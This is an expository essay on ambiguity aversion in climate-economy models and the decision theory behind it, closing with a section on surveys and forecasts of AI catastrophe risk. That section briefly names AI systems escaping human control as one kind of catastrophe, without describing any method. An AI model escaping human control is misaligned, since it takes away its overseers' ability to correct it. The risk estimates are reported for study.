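Ambiguity aversion counts against the option whose probabilities the decision-maker trusts least. In climate models that is usually inaction, because experts disagree most about a very hot world. For a private investor it is usually investing. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that some investments are acceptable under risk but not under an equivalent ambiguity, and that the reverse never happens. The analysis is for green finance, where an investor can refuse a doubtful project and keep the money somewhere safer. An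 investor and a planner could therefore share a distrust of probabilities and still disagree about whether to build a wind farm.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two kinds of precaution. Suppose both experts put the probability of catastrophe without any policy at 30 per cent. Emission cuts would lower their estimates to 5 and 25 per cent. An untried method of cooling the planet would leave them at 0 and 30 per cent, because one expert thinks it would work perfectly and the other thinks it would do nothing. Both policies lower the average to 15 per cent, so an ambiguity-neutral planner would pay the same for either. A planner with an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 10 would pay 0.107 for the emission cuts and 0.064 for the untried method. The same planner would also value an AI safety measure less if experts disagreed about its effect.

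## How large are the effects in climate-economy models?

How much a planner's distrust of the model should change a carbon tax depends on how much welfare tipping would destroy, how strongly the planner dislikes ambiguity, and which part of the model the planner distrusts. Estimates vary widely. In Berger and colleagues' work on the Atlantic current, distrust of the experts raised the carbon price by only about 3 per cent. In other models, distrust raises the price by 6 per cent, raises it by two thirds, or more than triples it.

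### A single unknown threshold

Lemoine and Traeger calculate the optimal carbon tax that an ambiguity-neutral planner would set each year on a path where the world happens never to tip. With no threat of tipping, the tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The 2015 tax rises to $13.50 if crossing the threshold would increase the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 6°C, and to $14 if crossing it would cut the flow of carbon into oceans, soils and forests by 75 per cent. The threat of the stronger warming feedback also lowers peak warming from 3.3 to 2.8°C.

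Lemoine and Traeger represent distrust with a coefficient γ, which measures aversion to uncertainty about where the threshold lies. At γ = 2, this aversion equals the planner's aversion to ordinary risk, so the planner is neutral to ambiguity. Raising γ to 100, a value they call extreme, increases the 2015 tax by 6 per cent for the middle-strength version of either tipping point. By 2050 the increase is 12 per cent for the warming feedback and 7 per cent for the weaker carbon sinks. Peak warming falls by less than 0.2°C. These figures date from 2012, and Lemoine and Traeger again conclude in their 2016 article that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

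The effect is small partly because ambiguity aversion amplifies only the part of the tax that comes from tipping. If that part is about a fifth of the tax, a 6 per cent rise in the whole tax means that the tipping part has risen by about 30 per cent. That is far below the threefold multiplier in the earlier worked example, where the aversion coefficient times the loss was 2. The planner in the climate model loses less from tipping because policy adjusts to the new climate afterwards.

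The effects of the two tipping points diverge by 2050 because the amplification grows with the loss. The loss from stronger feedbacks rises over the century as carbon dioxide accumulates. Weaker sinks are harmful even if the threshold is crossed early, because land and oceans can then release carbon for a time whatever the planner does.

In this model, beliefs about the threshold affect the tax more than ambiguity aversion does. The 6 per cent effect of ambiguity aversion on a tax between $10 and $13.50 is 60 to 80 cents. Lowering the upper bound on the threshold from 4.27 to 3°C raises the 2015 tax to as much as $16.50 for an ambiguity-neutral planner, an increase of at least $2.50. In a 2011 version with somewhat different tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger also concluded that the possibility of tipping matters more for the social cost of carbon than ambiguity about the threshold.

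Ambiguity aversion would have a larger effect in a world with several tipping points. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, find that several tipping points nearly double today's optimal tax and lower peak warming by about 1°C. Tipping would then account for almost half of the tax. If extreme ambiguity aversion still increased that part by 30 per cent, the whole tax would rise by about 15 per cent instead of 6.

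### Disasters that strike again and again

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, replace the single threshold with sudden disasters, each of which permanently destroys a random share of world consumption. In one calibration, each degree of warming adds 4 percentage points to the annual rate of disasters, and the average disaster destroys 1.6 per cent of consumption. At 3°C of warming, a disaster would occur about every eight years. In the other calibration, disasters are half as frequent and twice as large, so the expected damage is the same.

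They calculate the social cost of carbon on a business-as-usual path, with no new climate policy and warming of 3.87°C by 2100. The result is the harm from one more tonne emitted under current policy. It is not the tax a planner would choose, because that tax would change the path.

The planner distrusts both the frequency and the size of disasters in the benchmark model. As in the cash manager's problem, the planner considers every model within a fixed relative-entropy distance of the benchmark and acts on the worst one. With frequent small disasters, the worst model has 30 per cent more of them, and the average loss is 2.1 per cent instead of 1.6. To judge whether that is too much distrust, Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen ask how often someone who had watched consumption for 100 years would wrongly guess whether the benchmark or the worst model produced it. The error rate is 32 per cent,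 compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, so considerable doubt would remain.

The table gives their results in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, converted from dollars per tonne of carbon. The elasticity of substitution measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another. The planner is risk-averse in every row, so the last column isolates the effect of distrust.

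| Elasticity of substitution | Disasters | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent, small | $52 | $92 | 77% |
| 1 | Rarer, larger | $57 | $104 | 82% |
| 1.5 | Frequent, small | $98 | $163 | 66% |
| 1.5 | Rarer, larger | $107 | $181 | 69% |
| 1.5, emissions vary with output | Frequent, small | $100 | $166 | 65% |
| 1.5, emissions vary with output | Rarer, larger | $109 | $183 | 69% |

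The 77 per cent in the first row comes directly from the worst-case model. A risk-averse planner counts the average disaster as a sure loss of 1.74 per cent under the benchmark and 2.37 per cent under the worst case, which is 1.36 times as large. Disasters are also 1.30 times as frequent under the worst case, and multiplying the two ratios gives 1.77, an increase of 77 per cent. The path of emissions and the size of the benchmark damage cancel out of this calculation, so a different climate scenario would change the dollar amounts but not the percentage.

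With an elasticity of 1.5, distrust also raises the discount rate, which offsets part of the first effect. A planner who expects worse disasters prefers to consume more now and save less, and so discounts future damage more heavily. The paper's formula implies that, at 3°C of warming, the discount rate rises from about 1.57 to 1.62 per cent. Because the higher rate applies over centuries, this small rise cuts the increase in the social cost of carbon from 77 to 66 per cent. With an elasticity below 1, distrust lowers the discount rate and so increases the social cost of carbon further.

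The discount rate affects the social cost of carbon more than ambiguity aversion does. If the discount rate without climate risk were 0.5 per cent instead of 1.5, the ambiguity-averse planner's social cost of carbon would be above $540 per tonne. At 2.5 per cent, it would be less than half of $163.

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen suggest two likely reasons why their effect is so much larger than Lemoine and Traeger's. First, they set their planner's risk aversion and elasticity of substitution separately, whereas DICE uses one parameter for both. Second, their planner distrusts estimates of the damage itself, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's distrusts estimates of a change in the climate system that leads to damage later. The first reason probably explains little, because Lemoine and Traeger's utility function implies an elasticity of 0.5, and by the formula in *Discounting the Future* an elasticity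 below 1 should make the effect of distrust larger.

Direct distrust of damages is the more convincing reason, because it applies to all climate damage in the model and so raises the whole social cost of carbon. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen point out that a smooth rule for handling distrust, with a finite coefficient, would give a smaller increase than maxmin.

The planner in Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen's model does not learn from disasters, so its doubts about damages do not diminish over time. The robust planner in Rudik's 2020 model does learn about damages, and according to Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen, Rudik finds that this learning can bring large welfare gains.

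Distrusting the benchmark without learning improves the outcome only if the benchmark is wrong by enough. The robust planner in the earlier example acts on a worst-case hazard of 6.9 per cent when the benchmark is 1 per cent. Suppose the cost of protection rises with the square of the effort, and its benefit is proportional to the true hazard. The robust planner then does better than a neutral one only if the true hazard is above about 4 per cent, halfway between the two figures. If the benchmark is right, the extra protection is a loss, as house insurance is for most people who buy it.

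### Bad news and a clean technology

Barnett and colleagues let the planner respond to distrust in another way, by paying for research. Their model contains two sudden events. In the first, the world learns which of 20 equally likely curves correctly describes how steeply damages rise at high temperatures. This happens at some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming and becomes more likely as the world warms. Learning earlier is worse because the extra damage then starts building from a lower temperature. Unlike tipping, this event reveals harm without causing it. Barnett and colleagues note that climate scientists dispute whether global-scale tipping points exist.

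The second event is the discovery of a technology that lets the economy produce without emissions. Its annual probability is proportional to a stock of knowledge that grows with research spending. After the discovery, warming stops and news about damages no longer matters.

The planner distrusts the probabilities of both events and follows the entropy-penalty rule, with θ set at infinity, 0.1 or 0.05. Barnett and colleagues do not say which setting is right, because they see the degree of aversion as society's choice, but they report the worst-case probabilities so that readers can judge whether each setting is plausible. The clean technology has a 60 per cent chance of arriving before the damage news under the benchmark, but a worst-case chance of 47 per cent with θ = 0.1 and 22 per cent with θ = 0.05. In these worst cases, the average steepness of the damage curve rises by 26 and 64 per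 cent respectively, and average warming per tonne of carbon by only 2 and 5 per cent.

They also let the planner distrust one part of the model at a time. Each cell in the next table gives figures for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, in that order. The social cost of global warming is the welfare lost from slightly more warming, measured in units of consumption. An ambiguity-neutral planner spends 0.63 per cent of output on research and emits 9.32 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

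| What the planner distrusts | Research spending, % of output | Change in social cost of global warming | Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate models | 0.63 / 0.64 | about 0 / about 0 | 9.31 / 9.31 |
| Damages | 0.67 / 0.71 | +4% / +9% | 9.29 / 9.27 |
| Productivity of capital | 0.61 / 0.58 | −1% / −2% | 9.32 / 9.33 |
| Clean technology | 1.23 / 2.23 | +54% / +144% | 9.09 / 8.79 |
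| All four | 1.44 / 3.34 | +73% / +242% | 9.01 / 8.48 |

Distrust of the technology accounts for most of the response. A planner who prepares for a late discovery expects the economy to emit for longer, so each bit of warming today looks more harmful. Distrust of damages alone raises the social cost of global warming by 4 to 9 per cent, close to the 6 to 12 per cent that Lemoine and Traeger find for distrust of a threshold. Distrust of the climate models has almost no effect, although scientists have worked hard to narrow the differences between those models.

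Emissions fall far less than the social cost of warming rises, because cuts start from a low level and less than double when the value of a cut more than triples. In this model, the cost of cutting one more tonne grows with the square of the share already cut.

Research spending also depends on whether the planner has learned how bad the damages are. For a neutral planner, median spending is 1.57 per cent of output just before this news and 2.21 per cent just after it, as spending rises if the news is bad and falls if it is good. A distrustful planner (θ = 0.05) already spends heavily before the news, with medians of 5.91 per cent before and 5.40 per cent after.

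### Why research spending rises and then falls

More distrust doesn't always mean more research. Barnett and colleagues show this in a simpler version of the model, where damages are known and the discovery is the only event:

| θ | Research spending, % of output |
|---|---|
| infinite | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 2.88 |
| 0.009 | 2.43 |
| 0.008 | 2.00 |
| 0.007 | 1.55 |

They trace the pattern to two opposing forces. Distrust makes success look more distant, which discourages research. The median wait for the discovery is about 33 years under the benchmark, 43 years in the worst case with θ = 0.1, and 66 years with θ = 0.05. But distrust also increases the gain from success, because it lowers expected welfare more before the discovery, while the planner is still exposed to the uncertainty, than afterwards.

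Their formulas show how the two combine. Let G be the gain in continuation value from the discovery. The adversary multiplies its arrival rate by exp(−G/θ). Taking this into account, the planner values a small increase in the benchmark arrival rate in proportion to

θ · ( 1 − exp(−G/θ) )

A neutral planner would value a higher chance of a breakthrough in proportion to its gain, G. With G = 1 and θ = 0.5, a robust planner would value it at 0.43. If the event is harmful, with a loss of L, a robust planner would value a lower chance of it at θ · (exp(L/θ) − 1), which is 3.19 when L = 1. For an event of fixed size, a planner with this much distrust of the model would pay about three times as much as a neutral one to make a disaster less likely, but less than half as much to make an equally important breakthrough more likely.

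As θ falls, research spending rises at first because G, the value of the discovery, rises too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discovery is worth 0.025 to a neutral planner, 0.05 to a planner with θ = 0.05 and 0.1 to a planner with θ = 0.01. They would value a small increase in the arrival rate in proportion to 0.025, 0.032 and 0.010. The expression in the formula can never exceed θ, however large the gain, so once θ is low enough, a larger gain cannot make up for the planner's doubt that the discovery will come.

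Research spending starts to fall only at extreme levels of distrust. If θ = 0.05 halves the worst-case arrival rate, as the doubling of the median wait suggests, the same gain at θ = 0.01 would cut the rate to about 3 per cent of the benchmark, so the planner would almost rule out the discovery. Across the reported range, a distrustful planner always spends more on research than a neutral one, and still spends about twice as much at θ = 0.007, the lowest value in the table.

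Private investors may react to the same doubts in the opposite way. *Green Ambiguity* (Carli, 2025) models an economy with a polluting and a green sector, in which ambiguity-averse people base decisions on pessimistic expectations of the green sector's productivity. In the short term, a loss of confidence can move investment into the polluting sector and raise emissions. Barnett and colleagues' planner counts the damage that a clean technology would end, but an investor who ignores that damage considers only the project's uncertain returns. Carli finds that combining an environmental tax with a green subsidy can partly correct the imbalance.

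### Comparing the sizes

| Model | What the planner distrusts | Response measured | Effect of distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | The location of one threshold | Optimal carbon tax | +6% in 2015, +7% to +12% in 2050 |
| Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen | The frequency and size of repeated disasters | Social cost of carbon without new policy | +65% to +82% |
| Barnett and colleagues, damages only | How steeply damages will rise | Social cost of global warming | +4% to +9% |
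| Barnett and colleagues, technology only | When a clean technology will arrive | Research spending | 2 to 3.5 times as high |
| Barnett and colleagues, everything | All of the above and more | Current emissions | −3% to −9% |

The effect is large when the planner distrusts something that governs most of the future harm from carbon, such as the size of every disaster or the date when emissions end, and small when the planner distrusts only one extra danger and takes ordinary damages as known. Lemoine and Traeger's model and the damages-only version of Barnett and colleagues' model are both of the second kind, and their effects are similar in size even though the models use different rules for handling distrust.

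The choice of response matters just as much, because distrust can seem to dominate climate policy or hardly affect it depending on which response is reported. In Barnett and colleagues' model with θ = 0.05, distrust of everything more than triples the social cost of global warming, multiplies research spending by five and cuts current emissions by only 9 per cent.

The models also assume different amounts of distrust, with no common scale for measuring it. A partial comparison is possible. Barnett and colleagues note that, setting aside the weights on the climate models, their robust planner behaves like one who trusts the probabilities but has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 11 (for θ = 0.1) or 21 (for θ = 0.05). Lemoine and Traeger's γ is also a coefficient of relative risk aversion, applied only to the threshold, and they raise it to 100. Their small effect is therefore unlikely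 to be due to too little aversion.

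## Is ambiguity aversion reasonable, and how much of it should a planner have?

Economists who include ambiguity aversion in a climate model have to choose how much to assume, and some other economists think a planner should have none. In their view, a planner with several models should weight each by how likely it is to be right, average the models' probabilities, and treat the result as an ordinary probability.

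Berger and Marinacci show how much the choice of decision rule can matter, using 33 models that combine 11 estimates of the climate's response to emissions with three damage functions. A planner who knew which model was right would cap total emissions since preindustrial times at between 1.54 and 2.26 trillion tonnes of carbon, depending on the model. A planner who averages the models chooses 1.85. The smooth ambiguity rule, with an aversion of 15 to model uncertainty and 1.5 to risk, gives 1.81. Maxmin over two priors gives 1.77, and considering only the worst model gives 1.54. At current emissions of a little over 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, the smooth rule allows about four fewer years of emissions than averaging does, and the worst-model rule about thirty fewer.

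### The case for averaging

The usual argument for averaging starts from Savage's axioms, especially his sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a result that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes ambiguity prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefers a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". Adding a prize for yellow turns the bet on red into "not blue" and the bet on blue into "not red", so these preferences violate the principle, which requires anyone who prefers red to blue to prefer "not blue" to "not red".

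The philosopher John Broome, whom Berger and Marinacci quote, applies this to global warming. He thinks a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to adopt a precautionary principle. His advice to policymakers is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, add that people who break the principle behave in ways most economists would call absurd, such as refusing information or letting sunk costs affect their choices.

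A small example shows how this can happen. A fair coin has landed out of sight, and a person will win $100 if it shows heads. The person could swap the bet for a sure $40 but keeps it because it is worth $50. A friend has drawn a ball from an urn of red and black balls, in which the share of red could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. The friend offers to say whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

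If they match, the chance of heads equals the share of red balls, and if they don't, it equals the share of black balls. Either way it is between 30 and 70 per cent. A person who updates every prior on the message and then applies maxmin will value the bet at $30 and take the $40. This person is dynamically inconsistent, because before hearing the message they want to keep the bet whatever the friend says, but know they will give it up after either answer. They would pay up to $10 not to hear the free message. A Bayesian, who has a single prior and updates it on evidence, would never pay to avoid information, because they could always ignore it.

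Milder ambiguity aversion does less harm. Under the smooth rule with a coefficient of 2 (with the prize counted as one unit of welfare) and equal weights on shares of 30 and 70 per cent, the message lowers the value of the bet to about $46. The person keeps the bet but would still pay almost $4 not to hear the message.

Having the person stick to the original plan would restore consistency. But then someone who planned to hold the bet would keep it, while someone who first learned of the bet after hearing the same message would take the $40. The two have the same evidence and options and differ only in their past. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this kind of sensitivity to sunk costs.

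An ambiguity-averse planner's policy can also depend on how an economist describes the problem. In the earlier example of three experts, with the same θ, the planner acted on a hazard of 0.778 per cent if the planner distrusted the experts' weights and 5.4 per cent if the planner distrusted the average. A planner who averages the experts' estimates acts on 0.774 per cent under both descriptions. Critics of Al-Najjar and Weinstein have to explain why the description should matter so much.

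### What recursive rules give up

The planning equations for tipping avoid dynamic inconsistency by working backwards. The planner decides what to do in each possible future state, then values today's options assuming those choices will follow. In the coin example, a person who reasons this way foresees taking the $40 after either message, so the bet with the message is worth $40 from the start and the plan matches the later choice.

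Under the recursive rule, the bet is still worth $50 without the message and $40 with it, so the aversion to information remains and the value of a gamble depends on the order in which news arrives. The rule also treats the person as if heads might have a probability of only 30 per cent, although everyone knows the coin is fair. This is because the rule makes the early and late valuations agree by letting the worst prior after a match differ from the worst prior after a mismatch, and together these two priors imply a biased coin.

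Robust control with a single benchmark avoids this. If half the balls are red under the benchmark, the message does not change the value of the bet at any θ. The planner is consistent because the rule works like extra risk aversion. But the rule also treats known and unknown odds alike, so the planner distrusts the fair coin as much as the urn and would be indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns. To separate known odds from unknown ones, an economist has to apply distrust only to the weights on different models, which brings back the aversion to information.

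Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the dynamic problems are disconcerting but does not think they settle the question. He argues that if ambiguity aversion is rational, these problems may be real features of acting under ambiguity, and economists may have to get used to them.

### When no prior is justified

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object to the first step, the choice of a prior. They imagine a public talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites", whose listeners don't know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammar or algebra. A Bayesian must still assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Choosing 50 per cent doesn't help, since the same reasoning would give 50 per cent to every variation on the claim. They think it irrational to pick a number and act as if it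 were known, even though any number is consistent with the axioms.

Their policy examples are more serious. A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, without knowing how many of each. A government must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree. If attacking is better when the probability of a weapons programme is 90 per cent, and not attacking is better when it is 20 per cent, a government that picks 90 per cent to satisfy an axiom cannot justify its choice.

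Savage's axioms also allow clearly unreasonable beliefs. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them and never learn otherwise, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs must be consistent with the evidence and with each other. When these demands conflict, there may be no perfectly rational choice, though some compromises are better than others.

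In a milder example from medicine, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators from medical institutions. The calculators estimated his chance of developing heart disease within ten years at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. He could average these figures, but he would have to decide how much weight to give each calculator. They ask why he should be committed to his own choice when equally reasonable people would choose differently.

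Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in *Rejoinder* (2009). They credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing a gap in the Bayesian method, which has no criterion for what makes a belief reasonable and no account of how people should form one.

Gilboa and colleagues also question whether the sure-thing principle applies to policy. In the urn with 90 balls, people can easily check whether the ball they drew was yellow. To show that Ellsberg's two-urn choices violate the principle, one has to imagine an event such as "black from the first urn and red from the second, or the reverse", which nobody observes because a person draws from only one urn. Policy choices are like the two-urn case, because a government that goes to war never learns what would have happened had it stayed at peace. A planner who stops at 1.51°C likewise never learns whether 1.52°C would have been safe.

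The argument from missing evidence supports maxmin better than it supports the smooth rule or robust control. Those two rules still start from one prior or benchmark, and in the tipping model that prior is uniform up to 4.27°C. If an arbitrary prior is a poor basis for an important decision, it is still a poor basis after the planner adds a concave f. Under maxmin, the planner can keep every prior that the evidence allows, though somebody still has to decide which priors to include.

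Gilboa and colleagues mention another response, keeping to a default unless there is good reason to leave it. For the vaccine the default might be common medical practice, and in the case of war it is peace. Berger and Marinacci point out that the default for the climate has usually been to wait and see, so this rule would favour the existing emissions policy. In their example, a cap on emissions below 1.54 trillion tonnes is too strict under every model, and one above 2.26 trillion is too lax. Between those figures the models give different answers, so a default would determine the policy.

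Christian Traeger, who built the tipping model with Derek Lemoine, has proposed axioms that justify the extra aversion differently. They attach a degree of confidence to each probability, so a gamble on trusted odds can be treated differently from a gamble on guessed odds even when the probabilities are equal. The usual axioms of expected utility hold within each kind of gamble, but a person may be more averse to gambles based on guesses. The axioms make that attitude coherent but don't require it, so an ambiguity-neutral planner also satisfies them.

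Nehring accepts Gilboa and colleagues' starting point but rejects ambiguity aversion as the answer. He thinks a person without a justified prior should look for a robust choice, meaning one that does not rest on an arbitrary hope or fear. In his version of Pascal's wager, Blaise considers any probability of God's existence from 0 to 10 per cent reasonable. A religious life is worth 9 if God exists and −1 if not, while a secular life is worth −10 if God exists and 0 if not, so religion is better if the probability is above 5 per cent. Blaise chooses religion because it offers greater hope and security.

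Then Nehring adds rival gods, each of whom punishes followers of the others with −11. Blaise has no reason to prefer any one faith, and if there are more than 20, choosing one at random is worse than a secular life, whichever god exists and even if none does. To choose a particular faith, he would have to act as if its god had at least a 5 per cent chance of existing, and he cannot believe that of all of them. Nehring concludes that Blaise should choose the secular life, and accepts that a robust choice can depend on what other options are available, contrary to standard theory.

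The same reasoning limits precaution against speculative disasters. A planner who refuses to rule out one such disaster may think an expensive defence against it is worthwhile. But if there are thirty equally speculative disasters, and defending against one leaves the world more exposed to the others, refusing to rule them out gives no reason to choose any particular defence.

### Measuring distrust in the laboratory

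Anyone who accepts ambiguity aversion still has to choose a coefficient or a value of θ. Berger and Marinacci cite experiments by Berger and Valentina Bosetti in which both students and working policymakers were more averse to model uncertainty than to risk. This finding supports a concave f, but the participants' choices are harder to turn into a number for a planner.

Suppose a subject thinks every mix of red and black balls in the unknown urn is equally likely, and finds a $100 bet on drawing red from it as good as the same bet on an urn known to have 42 red balls out of 100. With an exponential f, this implies a coefficient of ambiguity aversion of about 0.02 per dollar. If the subject has wealth of $50,000, the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion is roughly 1,000, ten times the value that Lemoine and Traeger called extreme. A planner with that coefficient, facing losses the size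 of a national economy, would behave almost exactly as under maxmin.

Small bets can show that people dislike ambiguity, but not how the dislike grows with the stakes. It is also unclear whether a planner should share this dislike. Gilboa and colleagues say that a theory of rational choice should describe how people would like to behave, not necessarily how they do, so the choices that matter are those subjects would still defend after reflection.

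### Could the data tell the models apart?

Robust control offers a test of how much ambiguity aversion is reasonable that doesn't depend on tastes. Someone sees a record of past events and guesses whether the benchmark or the worst-case model produced it, choosing the model that makes the record more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the error rate when the benchmark is true and the error rate when the worst-case model is true. At 50 per cent the guess is no better than a coin toss, and near zero the data would almost always distinguish the two models. Economists often lower θ only until this probability reaches about 10 per cent, because they see no point in fearing a model that the evidence rules out.

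If a disaster can happen repeatedly and has a benchmark probability of 1 per cent a year, its worst-case probability is 6.9 per cent when θ = 0.5 and the loss is 1.

| Length of record | Best rule for guessing | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Choose the worst case after 1 or more disasters | 21% |
| 50 years | Choose the worst case after 2 or more | 11% |
| 100 years | Choose the worst case after 4 or more | 5% |

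A planner with fifty years of records could reasonably keep θ = 0.5, but one with a century of records probably could not.

The test cannot distinguish between models that differ only about an event that has never had a chance to occur. If two models agree about every temperature the world has already passed and differ only about higher ones, both give the existing record the same probability, so the detection error is 50 per cent however much they differ about the next step. For the planner at 1.50°C, the benchmark hazard of the next 0.02 degrees is 0.7 per cent. The worst case is 5.1 per cent with θ = 0.5 and 99.4 per cent with θ = 0.1. The 99.4 per cent figure is absurd, but it passes the test as easily as the 5.1 per cent figure. More years at a constant temperature would not help, because the models differ only about what happens if warming continues.

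The same θ can therefore be well grounded in one part of a model but not in another. At θ = 0.05, the robust planner of Barnett and colleagues fears that capital productivity will fall short of the benchmark by 0.184 standard deviations of a typical year's shock. If that shortfall were constant, a test on a century of data would have a detection error of about 18 per cent, so the doubt is reasonable. The planner also believes that a long wait for a breakthrough in clean technology is more likely than it is in the benchmark. No record of past discoveries can test that belief, yet doubts about the technology account for most of the planner's response.

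### Looking at the worst case

The other check is whether the worst-case probabilities are plausible, an idea that Barnett and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Anyone who finds them implausible has a reason to reject the amount of distrust that produced them. Inspecting these probabilities also shows which part of the model the planner fears most.

This would rule out the 99.4 per cent hazard. It helps much less in choosing between worst-case hazards of 3 and 7 per cent, because a planner who could say which was too high would already have a fairly good idea of the probability. For a hazard without a record, inspection can therefore set a rough upper limit on distrust, but choosing a level below that limit is a matter of judgement.

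### Extreme settings

Some models stop working before distrust becomes infinite. In Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas's pollution model, even the best policy has a value of minus infinity if θ is too low to restrain the adversary. With the share of damage z held fixed, the lowest workable value follows from the square root in the planner's solution:

lowest θ = σ² / ( 1 + r²/(8sz) )

As before, σ² is the variance of the noise, s measures the damage, and r is the discount rate plus twice the decay rate. In the earlier example, this gives the limit of 18.75. The limit rises with the noise and the damage, because both make the adversary more effective. Without damage control, it would be 21.4.

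The recommended policy becomes absurd before θ reaches the limit. The next table shows the emissions the planner would choose if there were no pollution, with investment in damage control held fixed.

| θ | Emissions at a stock of zero |
|---|---|
| infinite | 5.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 |
| 25 | −2.5 |
| 20 | −18.6 |
| 18.75 | −140 |

At θ = 20 the planner removes 18.6 units a year from a clean environment because it fears that pollution will otherwise grow by about 36 units a year more than the benchmark predicts. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 5 units, so one year of data would reveal an error of that size. A planner who used detection errors to set θ would therefore choose a θ well short of the limit.

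A tipping point with a known, finite loss has no such limit. As θ falls, the worst-case hazard approaches 100 per cent and the value of the gamble approaches V1, which is finite. There is a limit again if the size of the loss is also uncertain and has no upper bound. If losses follow an exponential distribution, so that each extra unit of loss is less likely by a constant factor, the robust value is finite only if θ is larger than the average loss. If the probability of very large losses falls more slowly, as a power of their size, the value is minus infinity for any finite θ, so even slight distrust leaves the planner without a usable answer. An economist can avoid this by capping the loss, but if the cap is high, the robust policy depends mainly on where it is set.

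## How good are the estimates of AI catastrophe risk?

Every model discussed so far starts from a benchmark probability and works out how far a planner should rely on it. For a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), such as AI systems escaping human control or someone using AI to build a biological weapon, the only benchmarks are people's estimates. Nothing on that scale has happened, so there are no past cases to count.

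### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

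The best-known question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

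The median is fragile, since it would have fallen below 10 per cent if about twenty of those 1,489 people had answered 5 per cent instead of 10. An ambiguity-neutral planner who gives every respondent equal weight would also act on the mean of 18 per cent rather than the median.

Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The wording of questions also affects the answers. Respondents' median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. AI Impacts responds in its methods *FAQ* that it assigns different wordings at random to check for such effects,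 and that all three versions of the extinction question had medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023.

Other surveys add little independent evidence. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The paper warns that their answers probably repeat published expert polls in their training data. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating them.

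### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI.

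The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports figures from a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

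| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
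| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a higher figure than the 2022 experts for 2030, the same figure for 2050 and a slightly lower one for 2100. The two surveys asked different groups, and only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts have become more or less worried.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's questions on AI progress, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

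### Two numbers for "doom"

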